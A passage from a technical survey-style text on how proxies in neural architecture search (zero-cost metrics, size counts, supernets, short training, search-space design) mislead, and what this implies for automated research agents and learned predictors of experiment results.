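Tanaka and colleagues used the equal layer totals to prevent pruning from deleting a whole layer. They designed the score to compare weights within one network. Other researchers later summed the weights' scores to compare different networks, where the bias toward larger networks matters a great deal. Suppose a fully connected layer has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and its starting weights have the commonly used standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$. The average absolute weight is then about $1.13/\sqrt{d}$, so adding the layer multiplies $R$ by about $1.13\sqrt{d}$, or about nine when $d = 64$. Ning and colleagues proved that adding such a layer raises SynFlow, whether or not the layer makes the trained network more accurate.

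### Size as a baseline

If metrics reward size, the obvious comparison is with size itself. The simplest measures are the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input. A convolution with a $k \times k$ filter, $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels, applied to a map of $H \times W$ positions, has

$$\text{parameters} = k^2 C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{multiplications} = k^2 C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}} H W$$

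A 3×3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels has 2,304 weights and needs about 2.4 million multiplications on a 32×32 map. A 1×1 convolution needs a ninth of both, and a skip connection has no weights. When every cell has the same number of channels, counting parameters is therefore equivalent to counting convolutions, with each 3×3 convolution weighted nine times as heavily as a 1×1.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* compared 13 metrics, including both size counts, on 28 combinations of search space and task. Calculating the 1.5 million scores took 1,100 CPU-hours, an average of 2.6 seconds each. Almost all the metrics did well on NAS-Bench-201, the benchmark most papers used. But on TransNAS-Bench-101, which covers seven vision tasks, they did poorly on average at two, image reconstruction and room layout prediction. Outside NAS-Bench-201, several metrics that had done well on it, such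 as the gradient-based SNIP and GraSP, did worse on average than the size counts.

Activation overlap and operation count had the highest rank correlations overall. The linear correlation between the two scores averaged 0.94 across the benchmarks, so these results are hardly independent. Operation count also had the highest rank correlation, 0.65, in a small test on 100 networks from FBNet, a search space that has produced networks for practical use.

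*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a more direct test that kept the architectures the same and changed only the data. The test used 1,000 NAS-Bench-201 architectures, trained on two new datasets. One contains CIFAR-100 photographs projected onto a sphere and randomly rotated. The other contains random noise labeled by random neural networks. The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy.

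| Metric | CIFAR-100 | Spherical CIFAR-100 | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| Operation count | 0.71 | 0.02 | -0.07 |
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.01 | -0.31 |

SynFlow and parameter count use no data, so they rank the architectures identically for all three datasets and can't be right for all of them if the best architectures differ. Gradient norm uses a batch of data but did no better. The synthetic dataset is artificial, but the spherical one contains the same photographs as CIFAR-100.

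These metrics had looked general partly because researchers kept testing them on the same few benchmarks. By 2022, researchers had proposed at least 20 more metrics after Mellor and colleagues' original. If researchers develop many metrics on NAS-Bench-201 and publish the ones that do well there, the optimizer's curse applies to the metrics themselves, and their published correlations will be too high. A metric, or a language model that judges research ideas before any experiment, needs to be tested on problems that were not used to develop it.

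### Measuring and removing the bias

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* also measured which features each metric favours. The table gives some of the linear correlations it found. Cell size is the number of active operations in a cell, and the zen-score is another metric based on how an untrained network divides up its inputs.

| Score | Cell size (NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100) | Parameters (NAS-Bench-101) | Parameters (NAS-Bench-301) | Skip connections (NAS-Bench-301) |
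|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | -0.20 |
| Activation overlap | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.95 | -0.21 |
| Zen-score | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.99 | -0.33 |
| SNIP | -0.04 | 0.44 | 0.50 | -0.28 |
| True accuracy | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The last row shows how far each preference is justified. On NAS-Bench-101, accuracy had almost no linear relationship with size, but activation overlap and the zen-score still strongly favoured large networks. On NAS-Bench-301, larger networks were better on average. Supernets can also have a size bias, but in either direction. Zhang and colleagues' supernets favoured large models, while *A Surgery of the Neural Architecture Evaluators* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that its supernets overrated small models.

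A metric that tracks size this closely can hardly predict accuracy better than size does. If its correlation with size is $a$ and the correlation between size and accuracy is $b$, its own correlation with accuracy must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For the zen-score on NAS-Bench-301, $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.47$, so the limits are 0.34 and 0.59. The metric could therefore improve only modestly on the 0.47 from counting parameters, however well designed it is.

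The obvious remedy is to remove the preference. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* tested a simple correction,

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}$$

where $f(a)$ is the original score of architecture $a$, $b(a)$ is now the measured feature, such as cell size, and $C$ is a constant that controls the strength of the correction. Take two cells with invented scores of 30 and 24 and sizes of 6 and 4. With $C = 0$ the corrected scores are 5 and 6, so the smaller cell wins. With $C = 10$ they are 1.88 and 1.71, and the larger cell stays ahead. The order changes at $C = 4$. A very large $C$ divides every score by nearly the same number and leaves the ranking alone.

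The team chose $C$ in three ways: to remove the bias completely, to make the bias equal to the feature's correlation with true accuracy, or to maximize the metric's correlation with accuracy.

| Metric and feature | Original correlation with accuracy | Bias removed | Bias matched to accuracy | Best $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow, cell size (NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
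| SynFlow, cell size (NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet subset) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Weight norm, convolutions over pooling (NAS-Bench-201) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Activation overlap, convolutions over pooling (NAS-Bench-301) | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Operation count, skip connections (NAS-Bench-301) | 0.43 | 0.06 | -0.05 | 0.43 |

In the first row, SynFlow scored large cells higher than their accuracy justified, and a partial correction helped slightly. In the last two rows, the correction made the metric almost useless, and leaving the score unchanged worked best.

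A short calculation shows why the results differ so much. Let $r_{fy}$ be the metric's correlation with accuracy, $r_{fb}$ its correlation with the feature, and $r_{by}$ the feature's correlation with accuracy. Subtracting the part of the metric that a straight line can predict from the feature leaves a score whose correlation with accuracy is

$$\frac{r_{fy} - r_{fb}\,r_{by}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{fb}^2}}$$

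For SynFlow in the first row, this is (0.68 - 0.57 × 0.35)/0.82 ≈ 0.58, so most of its information was unrelated to cell size. For activation overlap it is (0.49 - 0.78 × 0.45)/0.63 ≈ 0.22, so more than half of its apparent predictive power came from favouring convolutions over pooling. Dividing, rather than subtracting a linear fit, lowered the value further, to 0.03.

Someone running a new search would not know which case applied. They would have to estimate how strongly the feature predicts accuracy to match the bias to it, and they would need the accuracies themselves to find the best $C$. Either way, they would have to train some architectures in full.

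### Newer metrics against size

Researchers have kept proposing metrics. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 existing scores on four search spaces. The team recalculated most of the scores under one procedure but took some of the TransNAS-Bench-101 figures from earlier work. In the fourth space, from NATS-Bench, all networks have the same wiring and differ only in how many channels each stage has. The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy for some of the scores and for the team's own method.

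| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Operation count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Activation overlap | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| MeCo | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.55 | -0.89 |
| AZ-NAS (four signals combined) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
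| CoRA-NAS without training | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CoRA-NAS with short training runs | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single metric robustly beats parameter count. But in their results, ZiCo beats it on all four search spaces, though only by 0.841 to 0.824 on the last. ZiCo gives higher scores to networks whose gradients are large and vary little.

ZiCo's better ranking did not lead to better choices, however. When each metric was used to pick the best of 3,000 NAS-Bench-201 architectures, repeated five times, ZiCo's picks had the same average accuracy as those with the most parameters on all three datasets (70.73% on CIFAR-100, for example), probably because they were the same networks. As of 2026, at least one metric ranks architectures better than parameter count does on these benchmarks, but the evidence that it would choose a better network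 is weak. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey, similarly found general-purpose metrics no better than parameter count.

MeCo is among the best metrics on NAS-Bench-201, but on the size space its ranking is almost the reverse of the true one. Yang and colleagues' table lists the correlation as an absolute value, 0.891, with a footnote about the sign. A search that picked the network with the highest MeCo score there would end up with one of the worst, and the scores alone would not reveal the problem. Another metric, SWAP, had a published correlation of 0.77 on NAS-Bench-101, but the team could reproduce only 0.40.

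### Combining metrics with a few full evaluations

A weak metric can still be useful if true accuracies are available to show how to interpret it. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* trained a predictor made of decision trees on 100 architectures with known accuracy and tested it on 1,000 others. The predictor received a description of each architecture's structure, the 13 metrics, or both. The table gives the Spearman correlation between its predictions and true accuracy, averaged over many trials.

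| Search space and task | Structure only | Metrics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.640 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| NAS-Bench-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 (micro), room layout | 0.582 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 (macro), segmentation | 0.900 | 0.807 | 0.876 |
| NAS-Bench-301, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 0.405 | 0.465 |

The best argument for zero-cost metrics is that a predictor can combine them and correct some of their biases without anyone having to identify those biases. The predictor learns from 100 trained networks which metrics matter for a task and which have the wrong sign. On room layout, where the metrics were poor on average, combining them raised the correlation from 0.582 to 0.844.

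The gain was much smaller in absolute terms on NAS-Bench-301, which represents the far larger DARTS space. The result of 0.465 is about the same as the linear correlation of 0.47 that parameter count alone achieves there. The metrics also add less when more true accuracies are available. With 1,000 trained networks, they raised the predictor's correlation only from 0.906 to 0.959 on NAS-Bench-201 and from 0.678 to 0.705 on NAS-Bench-301.

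Those correlations cover whole search spaces. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) tested how well metrics find the very best architectures. Each method chose 200 of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201 for full evaluation, and the team counted how many of the true top 100 for CIFAR-10 were among them. Regret is the accuracy shortfall from the best architecture in the space, given here as a percentage of that architecture's accuracy.

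| How the 200 were chosen | True top 100 found | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| Highest activation overlap | 0 | 0.91 |
| Product of the ranks from all 13 metrics | 0 | 1.34 |
| Highest SynFlow | 22 | 0.00 |
| TPE, a standard optimiser without metrics | 35.4 | 0.12 |
| ZAPS | 52.3 | 0.05 |

Activation overlap had the highest Spearman correlation of the 13 metrics, at 0.775. Under a bivariate normal model with that correlation, its 200 top-ranked architectures would include nearly half of the true top 100. They included none, and the best of the 200 was worse than the best of 200 random architectures usually is. SynFlow had a lower correlation but was the better choice for search, because its top 200 contained the best architecture in the space or one almost exactly as good.

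Combining all the metrics did not help, because many of them have the same errors. Parameter count and operation count, for example, have a correlation of 0.996 on this benchmark, so including both mostly counts size twice. ZAPS selects six metrics that don't duplicate one another too closely. It evaluates 50 architectures spread across the search space, trains a predictor on their accuracies, and uses it to choose two further batches of 75, retraining after the first. It favours architectures with a high predicted accuracy but adds some weight for those whose predictions are uncertain.

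Most of the advantage came from the metrics. The search found 31.1 of the top 100 architectures when the predictor received only each architecture's structure, and 47.8 when it received only the metrics. ZAPS chose its six metrics using the accuracies of the whole benchmark, which a real search would not have. This made little difference, since a search using the six metrics chosen for CIFAR-10 found 62.0 of the top 100 on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.8 for metrics chosen on CIFAR-100 itself. ZAPS's advantage is in finding many good architectures, as it was not clearly better than the strongest older methods at finding the single best one for CIFAR-10.

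CoRA-NAS uses short training runs in place of full evaluations. It first ranks candidates by combining five metrics with equal weight, dropping any metric whose ranking clearly contradicts the others. It then trains a sample of architectures for a small part of the normal schedule, predicts their final ranking from the early learning curves, and fits a model to correct the metrics' errors. On the size space, the combined metrics alone had a correlation of 0.747, worse than parameter count, and the correction raised it to 0.894.

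Yang and colleagues estimate that the training takes about 1% of the compute needed to train every architecture in the space. On NAS-Bench-201, that means training 1,000 networks for 30 epochs each, equivalent to 150 full runs of 200 epochs. This is not far below the 200 evaluations that ZAPS uses, so neither method is still zero-cost.

The short runs also improved the choice of network in the DARTS space. Yang and colleagues let each method select one architecture from a pool of 100,000 candidates, then trained each selected architecture five times. AZ-NAS, which uses no training, selected a network with a test error of 3.11%, compared with 3.09% for a randomly chosen network. CoRA-NAS's selection had an error of 3.04% without the short runs and 2.81% with them. One architecture per method is a small sample. In another test on the same space, however, assigning the learning curves to the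 wrong architectures removed the improvement in ranking, so the gain there came from information in the curves.

The approach failed outside vision. On a benchmark of recurrent networks for language, the combined metrics had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance, and the correction did not reliably improve that correlation. Validation loss after eight epochs had a correlation of about 0.92 for the networks that had trained, so the short runs were not the problem. But the model could not extend those results to untrained networks, because the description of each architecture contained too little information about its performance.

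## Bias in the search space

A proxy can only pick from the candidates that the search space contains, and people usually fix that space before any scoring begins. If the true accuracies in a space have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the normal model used earlier predicts that the top scorer among $n$ candidates will have an average accuracy of

$$\mu + \sigma\, r\, m_n$$

A better proxy raises only $r$. Whoever designs the space sets $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which can matter far more.

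In Yang and colleagues' sample from the DARTS space, the mean accuracy $\mu$ on CIFAR-10 was 97.03% and the standard deviation $\sigma$ was 0.23 percentage points. With 1,000 candidates, a proxy with $r = 0.7$ would select a network with about 97.55% accuracy. A perfect proxy would select one with about 97.78%, which is only three-quarters of a percentage point better, on average, than a network drawn at random.

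### Random choice as a baseline

The worst architecture in that sample reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%. When the team retrained 32 architectures with a new random seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Two random architectures from this space would typically differ by only about 0.26 points.

If accuracies are normally distributed, the tau of 0.48 between the two sets of runs corresponds to a linear correlation of about 0.68. The correlation between an architecture's accuracy in one run and its average over many runs is then $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.83$, so even a complete training run is a noisy proxy in this space.

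Random search should therefore do well here, but early papers had hardly tested it. The ENAS paper compared its result with one random architecture, and the DARTS paper's random baseline on CIFAR-10 included only 24. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. One version used successive halving to evaluate more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. The other used a supernet to score thousands of random architectures. It did this four times, then trained the four winners from scratch to choose among them.

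| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Perplexity on Penn Treebank text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with successive halving | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with a supernet | 2.85 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, second-order, rerun | 2.78 | 55.9 |

DARTS may have a small real advantage on images, since six runs of the random supernet method had errors between 2.85% and 3.00%. On text, the random method's lead over DARTS was probably luck, because a second run gave a perplexity of 56.5. The random method also needed tuning. The average error of the four architectures it selected fell from 3.45% with DARTS's settings to 3.03% after Li and Talwalkar adjusted the supernet's training.

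Yang and colleagues tested eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method's results with the average of eight random architectures from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the architectures found by search were worse than the random average. Only PDARTS beat it on all five datasets, by between 0.2% and 1.2%. Yu and colleagues had reported similarly small gains for three methods.

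### Training tricks and the outer structure

Since the search adds so little, the high accuracy of these networks must come mostly from something else. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS architectures with ten recipes. The simplest was 600 epochs of ordinary training. The most elaborate added several methods of image augmentation and regularisation, used wider layers and ran for 1,500 epochs. It raised accuracy by more than three points over the simplest, while the largest gain of any search method over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

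Yang and colleagues then replaced the operations in the search space with a deliberately poor set, which included plain 11×11 convolutions. Overall, 56 random networks from this space were only 0.18 points less accurate. They concluded that the hand-designed outer structure, meaning how each cell is organised and how cells stack into a network, is mostly responsible for the networks' accuracy. They inferred this largely by elimination, since they did not test a badly designed outer structure. However, they did find that changing the number of cells, which people choose by hand, affected accuracy much more than the choice of architecture.

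A research agent that edits a whole training script can change many settings that architecture searches kept fixed. It can therefore find larger improvements than an architecture search could, even with an equally poor proxy.

### Wide and shallow cells

A search space can also contain designs that a proxy systematically prefers. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) examined five well-known cells produced by different searches. It measured depth as the number of connections on the longest path through a cell, and width by how many nodes take their input directly from outside the cell. A cell with four internal nodes can have a depth as low as 2 and a width of up to $4c$, where $c$ is the width of one node. The DARTS cell has a depth of 3 and a width of $3.5c$, and the other cells also tend to be near the wide, shallow extreme.

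Shu and colleagues rewired these cells at random and trained the variants. The original DARTS cell learned fastest, and the deeper and narrower a variant was, the more slowly it learned. At ten times the normal learning rate, one deep variant did not learn. Changing a cell's operations while keeping its wiring had almost no effect on how fast it learned.

A simplified cell with only linear operations shows why the wiring matters. If node $i$ has weights $W_i$ and the cell's input is $x$, the node's output in the widest and narrowest cells is

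$$y_i^{\text{wide}} = W_i x, \qquad y_i^{\text{narrow}} = W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$$

In the narrow cell, a change to $W_i$ acts on a signal that all the earlier weights have already multiplied. Let $L_i$ be a limit on how abruptly the gradient for $W_i$ can change in the wide cell, and let $\lambda_j$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W_j$. Shu and colleagues proved that the corresponding limit in the narrow cell is

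$$L_i^{\text{narrow}} = L_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda_j$$

If every $\lambda_j$ is 1.5, the limit for the fourth node is 3.4 times as high. When gradients change more abruptly, training requires smaller steps, so the network learns more slowly.

The cells that learned fastest did not always reach the highest final accuracy. For four of the five popular cells, at least one of 13 rewired variants was more accurate on CIFAR-10 after training. This is weak evidence, because the best of 13 similar networks will often beat the original by luck. In a second test, the team rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. The error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The changes on CIFAR-10 were at most 0.19 points, similar to the effect of changing the random seed, but those on Tiny-ImageNet reached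 0.94 points.

Shu and colleagues infer that searches chose these cells because the cells do well in short or shared training. They did not rerun a search with longer training to confirm this, but the explanation fits the crossing learning curves described earlier. The preference did little damage here because nearly every cell in these spaces is good. In a space with more variation, selecting whatever trains fastest could lose much more accuracy.

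### How the spread of candidates changes a correlation

The same proxy can look excellent in one search space and poor in another. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$ in every space and are unrelated to the target. The earlier formula for its correlation with the target then becomes

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

The table uses an invented proxy with $\sigma_E = 0.5$ percentage points.

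| Spread of true accuracy, $\sigma$ (points) | Correlation | Expected gain from 1,000 candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (as in the DARTS space) | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.3 |

A proxy can show a weak correlation in the DARTS space and still work very well in other search spaces. Wrongly trusting a proxy is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because a high correlation across a varied set of candidates is weak evidence of how the proxy will rank similar ones.

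Mixing tiny and large networks is an easy way to produce such a correlation. Take a space with $k$ equally common sizes, and suppose that a larger network always beats a smaller one. A proxy that detects only size orders every pair of different sizes correctly and guesses when the sizes are the same. Since two random networks have the same size with probability $1/k$,

$$\text{share of pairs in the right order} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) + \frac{1}{2k} = 1 - \frac{1}{2k}, \qquad \tau = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

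With ten sizes, the proxy's tau is 0.9, but its tau within each size is zero, so it doesn't help an engineer who needs a network of one particular size. Calculating the correlation separately for each size exposes the problem.

A test of a research agent's score could be misleading for a similar reason. If the test includes programs that crash or barely learn, almost any score will separate them from the working ones. The changes a capable agent proposes are likely to be mostly sensible and similar in value, which makes them much harder to rank.

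### What research agents propose

An agent that can write any code has an almost unlimited search space in theory, but it explores only the changes its language model is likely to generate. If the model almost never generates a method, the search will miss it, however good the scoring is.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) repeated the random-search test with language models. It compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly asks language models to improve earlier programs, with asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that showed the model some earlier working programs, chosen at random, matched or beat it on six. The exact counts are uncertain because the team could afford only one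 ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

Changing the search space had a much larger effect. In one problem, where the task is to lower a known bound, all three methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The systems had not made this change themselves because they could not edit the formulation.

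Restricting an agent's options can also limit its performance. When Ferreira and colleagues confined language models to a fixed list of training settings, classical optimisers consistently beat them, and avoiding settings that caused training to run out of memory mattered more than trying a variety of settings. Letting the models edit the code narrowed the gap.

Even with full freedom, copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one's labels. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and measured variety by the Shannon entropy

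$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{11} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of active agents working on family $k$. If nine agents work on nine different families, $H$ is 3.17 bits, and if they all work on the same one it is zero. Without instructions about where to start, the agents quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. A second team, in which each agent started with a different research direction, kept its variety, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

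That comparison used one team per condition, and the assigned directions may have supplied useful ideas as well as variety. It is still good evidence that the agents left better methods untried when they followed their first choices.

A newer model shows the same tendency. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, asked four Claude Opus 5.5 agents to turn a raw language model with 4 billion parameters into a capable assistant. Within an hour, before any had written a note for the others, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Of the 447 datasets available, the agents looked at 43 and used 27, and they never ran a controlled comparison of their main dataset with an alternative.

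The team matched the developer's own assistant model in 104 hours. But its best score passed 60 within the first day and rose only about seven points over the next three. In the last two days, the winning model received no new training data, and the gains came from combining the agents' models and training them on their own answers.

An agent's own history can also narrow its ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often got stuck at quite different scores, each in its own region of similar solutions. They periodically split a run into several copies that kept the files but started with an empty conversation, then continued from the best copy. Across 13 tasks, this method's average normalised score was 44.4% higher than the score from picking the best of several independent runs with the same compute. Some of the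 narrowness therefore comes from the accumulated conversation, and clearing it helps without changing the model.

### When diverse ideas help

The largest controlled comparison found no link between variety and improvement, although the results above suggest that more variety should help. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agent designs on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, with the same language model and 100 experiments per run. They grouped each run's programs into families by code structure. The ratio of families to valid experiments had a Spearman correlation of 0.012 with the final improvement, which is indistinguishable from zero. Runs did slightly better when they moved further from the starting code (0.115) and when they concentrated on fewer directions (-0.140 for the number of directions).

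Other work, however, links diversity to better performance. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which presented an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents whose programs were more spread out did better on several of them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on a set of data-science competitions.

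Part of the conflict may be statistical. The 2026 correlations pool all 18 tasks, whose average improvements range from about 0.01 to 0.89 on the benchmark's scale. Differences between tasks can easily hide an effect of diversity within each one. The two versions also emphasise different measures. The spread used in 2025 had a positive correlation of 0.094 in the larger study, but this could be chance.

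The value of variety also depends on the task. In the 2026 study, a simple agent that keeps only improvements scored 0.192, almost level with the best tree search at 0.193. It ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth of seven where they rarely did. An agent that began the same way but branched out when progress stopped averaged 0.208. The researchers grouped the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test, but it suggests that variety may help a stuck agent and waste the time of one that is still improving.

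A third difference is that *FML-bench* measured variety within a single agent's run, while the weak-to-strong study varied the directions of agents working in parallel. For parallel agents, we can estimate what variety is worth. Suppose $K$ agents have normally distributed final results with the same average, and any two results have a correlation of $q$ because the agents share ideas. Measured in standard deviations of one agent's result, the best of them exceeds the average by

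$$\sqrt{1-q}\; m_K$$

For nine agents, this is 0.47 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.05 at $q = 0.5$. Assigning different directions that reduce $q$ from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore improves the team's best result by 0.58 standard deviations if the average stays the same. If the new directions lower the average by more than 0.58, the best result gets worse. The formula leaves out the benefits of sharing work, but it shows how variety can help one team and harm another.

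In *Athanor*, the less popular directions looked worse. After 36 hours, one agent noticed that all the models depended on the same data and trained a new one on other sources. It scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. A second alternative was also dropped after one round. But the agent's first model on the popular data had scored 49.7, and it reached 57.3 after the agent fixed a fault in its training. The team was comparing a new approach with one it had refined for a day and a half. The agents also knew more about training by then, so the alternatives may really have been worse, but one round was too short a test to tell.

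## What the record predicts for research agents

Each main proxy in architecture search has a counterpart in automated research that works in a similar way and should therefore fail in a similar way. In *Athanor*, for example, agents dropped two new approaches after one round of experiments each, much as architecture search eliminates architectures that learn slowly after a short training run.

| Architecture search | Automated research | Error they probably share |
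|---|---|---|
| Training for a few epochs | A short run with a fixed time limit | Favours changes that learn quickly |
| A supernet, whose shared weights score every candidate | A learned model that predicts the results of experiments | Misjudges the same kinds of change every time |
| A zero-cost metric | A language model's rating of an idea before any run | Favours visible features that only sometimes go with good results |
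| A hand-designed search space | The ideas a language model tends to propose | Leaves out some better designs |

The short run is the closest match, because it is the same method applied to a wider range of changes. Under a time limit, unlike a fixed number of epochs, a change that doubles the time per training step halves the number of steps. A five-minute limit therefore works against larger models, whereas many zero-cost metrics favour them.

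A supernet resembles a learned predictor less closely, because a supernet trains on the task's own data, while a predictor usually takes the candidate's code as input. But each applies one set of learned parameters to every candidate, so either can repeat an error across a whole search.

### Learned predictors of experiments

In machine learning, a world model is a model that predicts the consequences of an action. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used one to train research agents by reinforcement learning on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Normally, every solution an agent writes has to run before the agent can receive a reward. Yang and colleagues instead had a frozen copy of the agent's original language model read each solution and predict its score. They write the predicted score of solution $i$ as

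$$\hat r_i = r_i + b_i + \xi_i$$

where $r_i$ is the real score, $b_i$ is a systematic bias and $\xi_i$ is random noise. This is the same split as $P = T + B + N$ for architectures. They proved that after $k$ training steps, the agent's expected score $\mathbb{E}[J_k]$ falls short of the best achievable score $J^*$ by at most

$$J^* - \mathbb{E}[J_k] \le \varepsilon(k) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon(k)$ is the limit for training on real results, $B$ is now the largest bias, and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. Smaller training steps reduce the noise term, but neither smaller steps nor longer training reduces the bias term.

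Bias does harm only when it differs between attempts at the same task. The training method compares eight attempts and rewards each by how far its score is above the group's average, so a bias that adds the same amount to all eight cancels out. Similarly, a proxy can underestimate every architecture and still rank them correctly.

The table gives the agents' average leaderboard percentile on 14 competitions they had not trained on.

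| Source of rewards | Agent with 4 billion parameters | Agent with 9 billion parameters | GPU-hours (smaller, larger agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | none |
| Real runs | 15.2 | 18.8 | 883, 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 269, 330 |
| Predictions corrected with about 10% real runs | 16.4 | 21.6 | 286, 349 |

Training on predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement from real runs, using less than a third of the compute. With two corrections, the agents did better than those trained entirely on real runs. One corrects bias by fitting an increasing function that converts predicted scores into real ones, and the other handles noise by giving real runs more weight when the predictions are noisy. The bias correction helped more.

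However, the bias correction uses an increasing function, which can stretch or compress the predicted scores but can't reverse the order of two solutions. The proof that the bias eventually disappears assumes that better solutions already get higher predictions on average. Supernets did not satisfy that assumption, because a 3×3 convolution led them to rank some worse networks above better ones. If a world model overrates a technique in the same way, the fitted function will leave the mistake in place, and only the rewards from real runs will counteract it.

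In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model instead of only prompting one. They trained it on the logs of almost 500,000 programs to predict a new program's error messages, training log and validation score from its code. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on the 17 competitions in its training data, but for only 53.3% on three other competitions.

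The search method used by Ko and colleagues compares four candidate programs at each step. In one test, choosing the highest predicted score led to an average leaderboard percentile of 38.6, and adding a bonus for uncertain predictions raised it to 45.4. The difference was much smaller in the main experiment, at 50.2 without the bonus and 52.1 with it. Ko and colleagues also do a real run of every program whose predicted score would be a new record, which is sensible because the optimizer's curse is worst for record scores.

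Past results can improve a language model's predictions without fine-tuning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. Without these records, Claude Opus 5's predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with real gains in five of the settings. Records from the same setting raised the average to 0.77. In a separate test on five language-model training setups, records from the other setups raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* similarly found that calibrating its zero-cost metrics with 100 trained networks improved predictions.

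Which experiments supply the records also matters. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) adds the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to the records during the search, so it can learn from errors on the proposals it is most likely to choose.

### Rating ideas before any run

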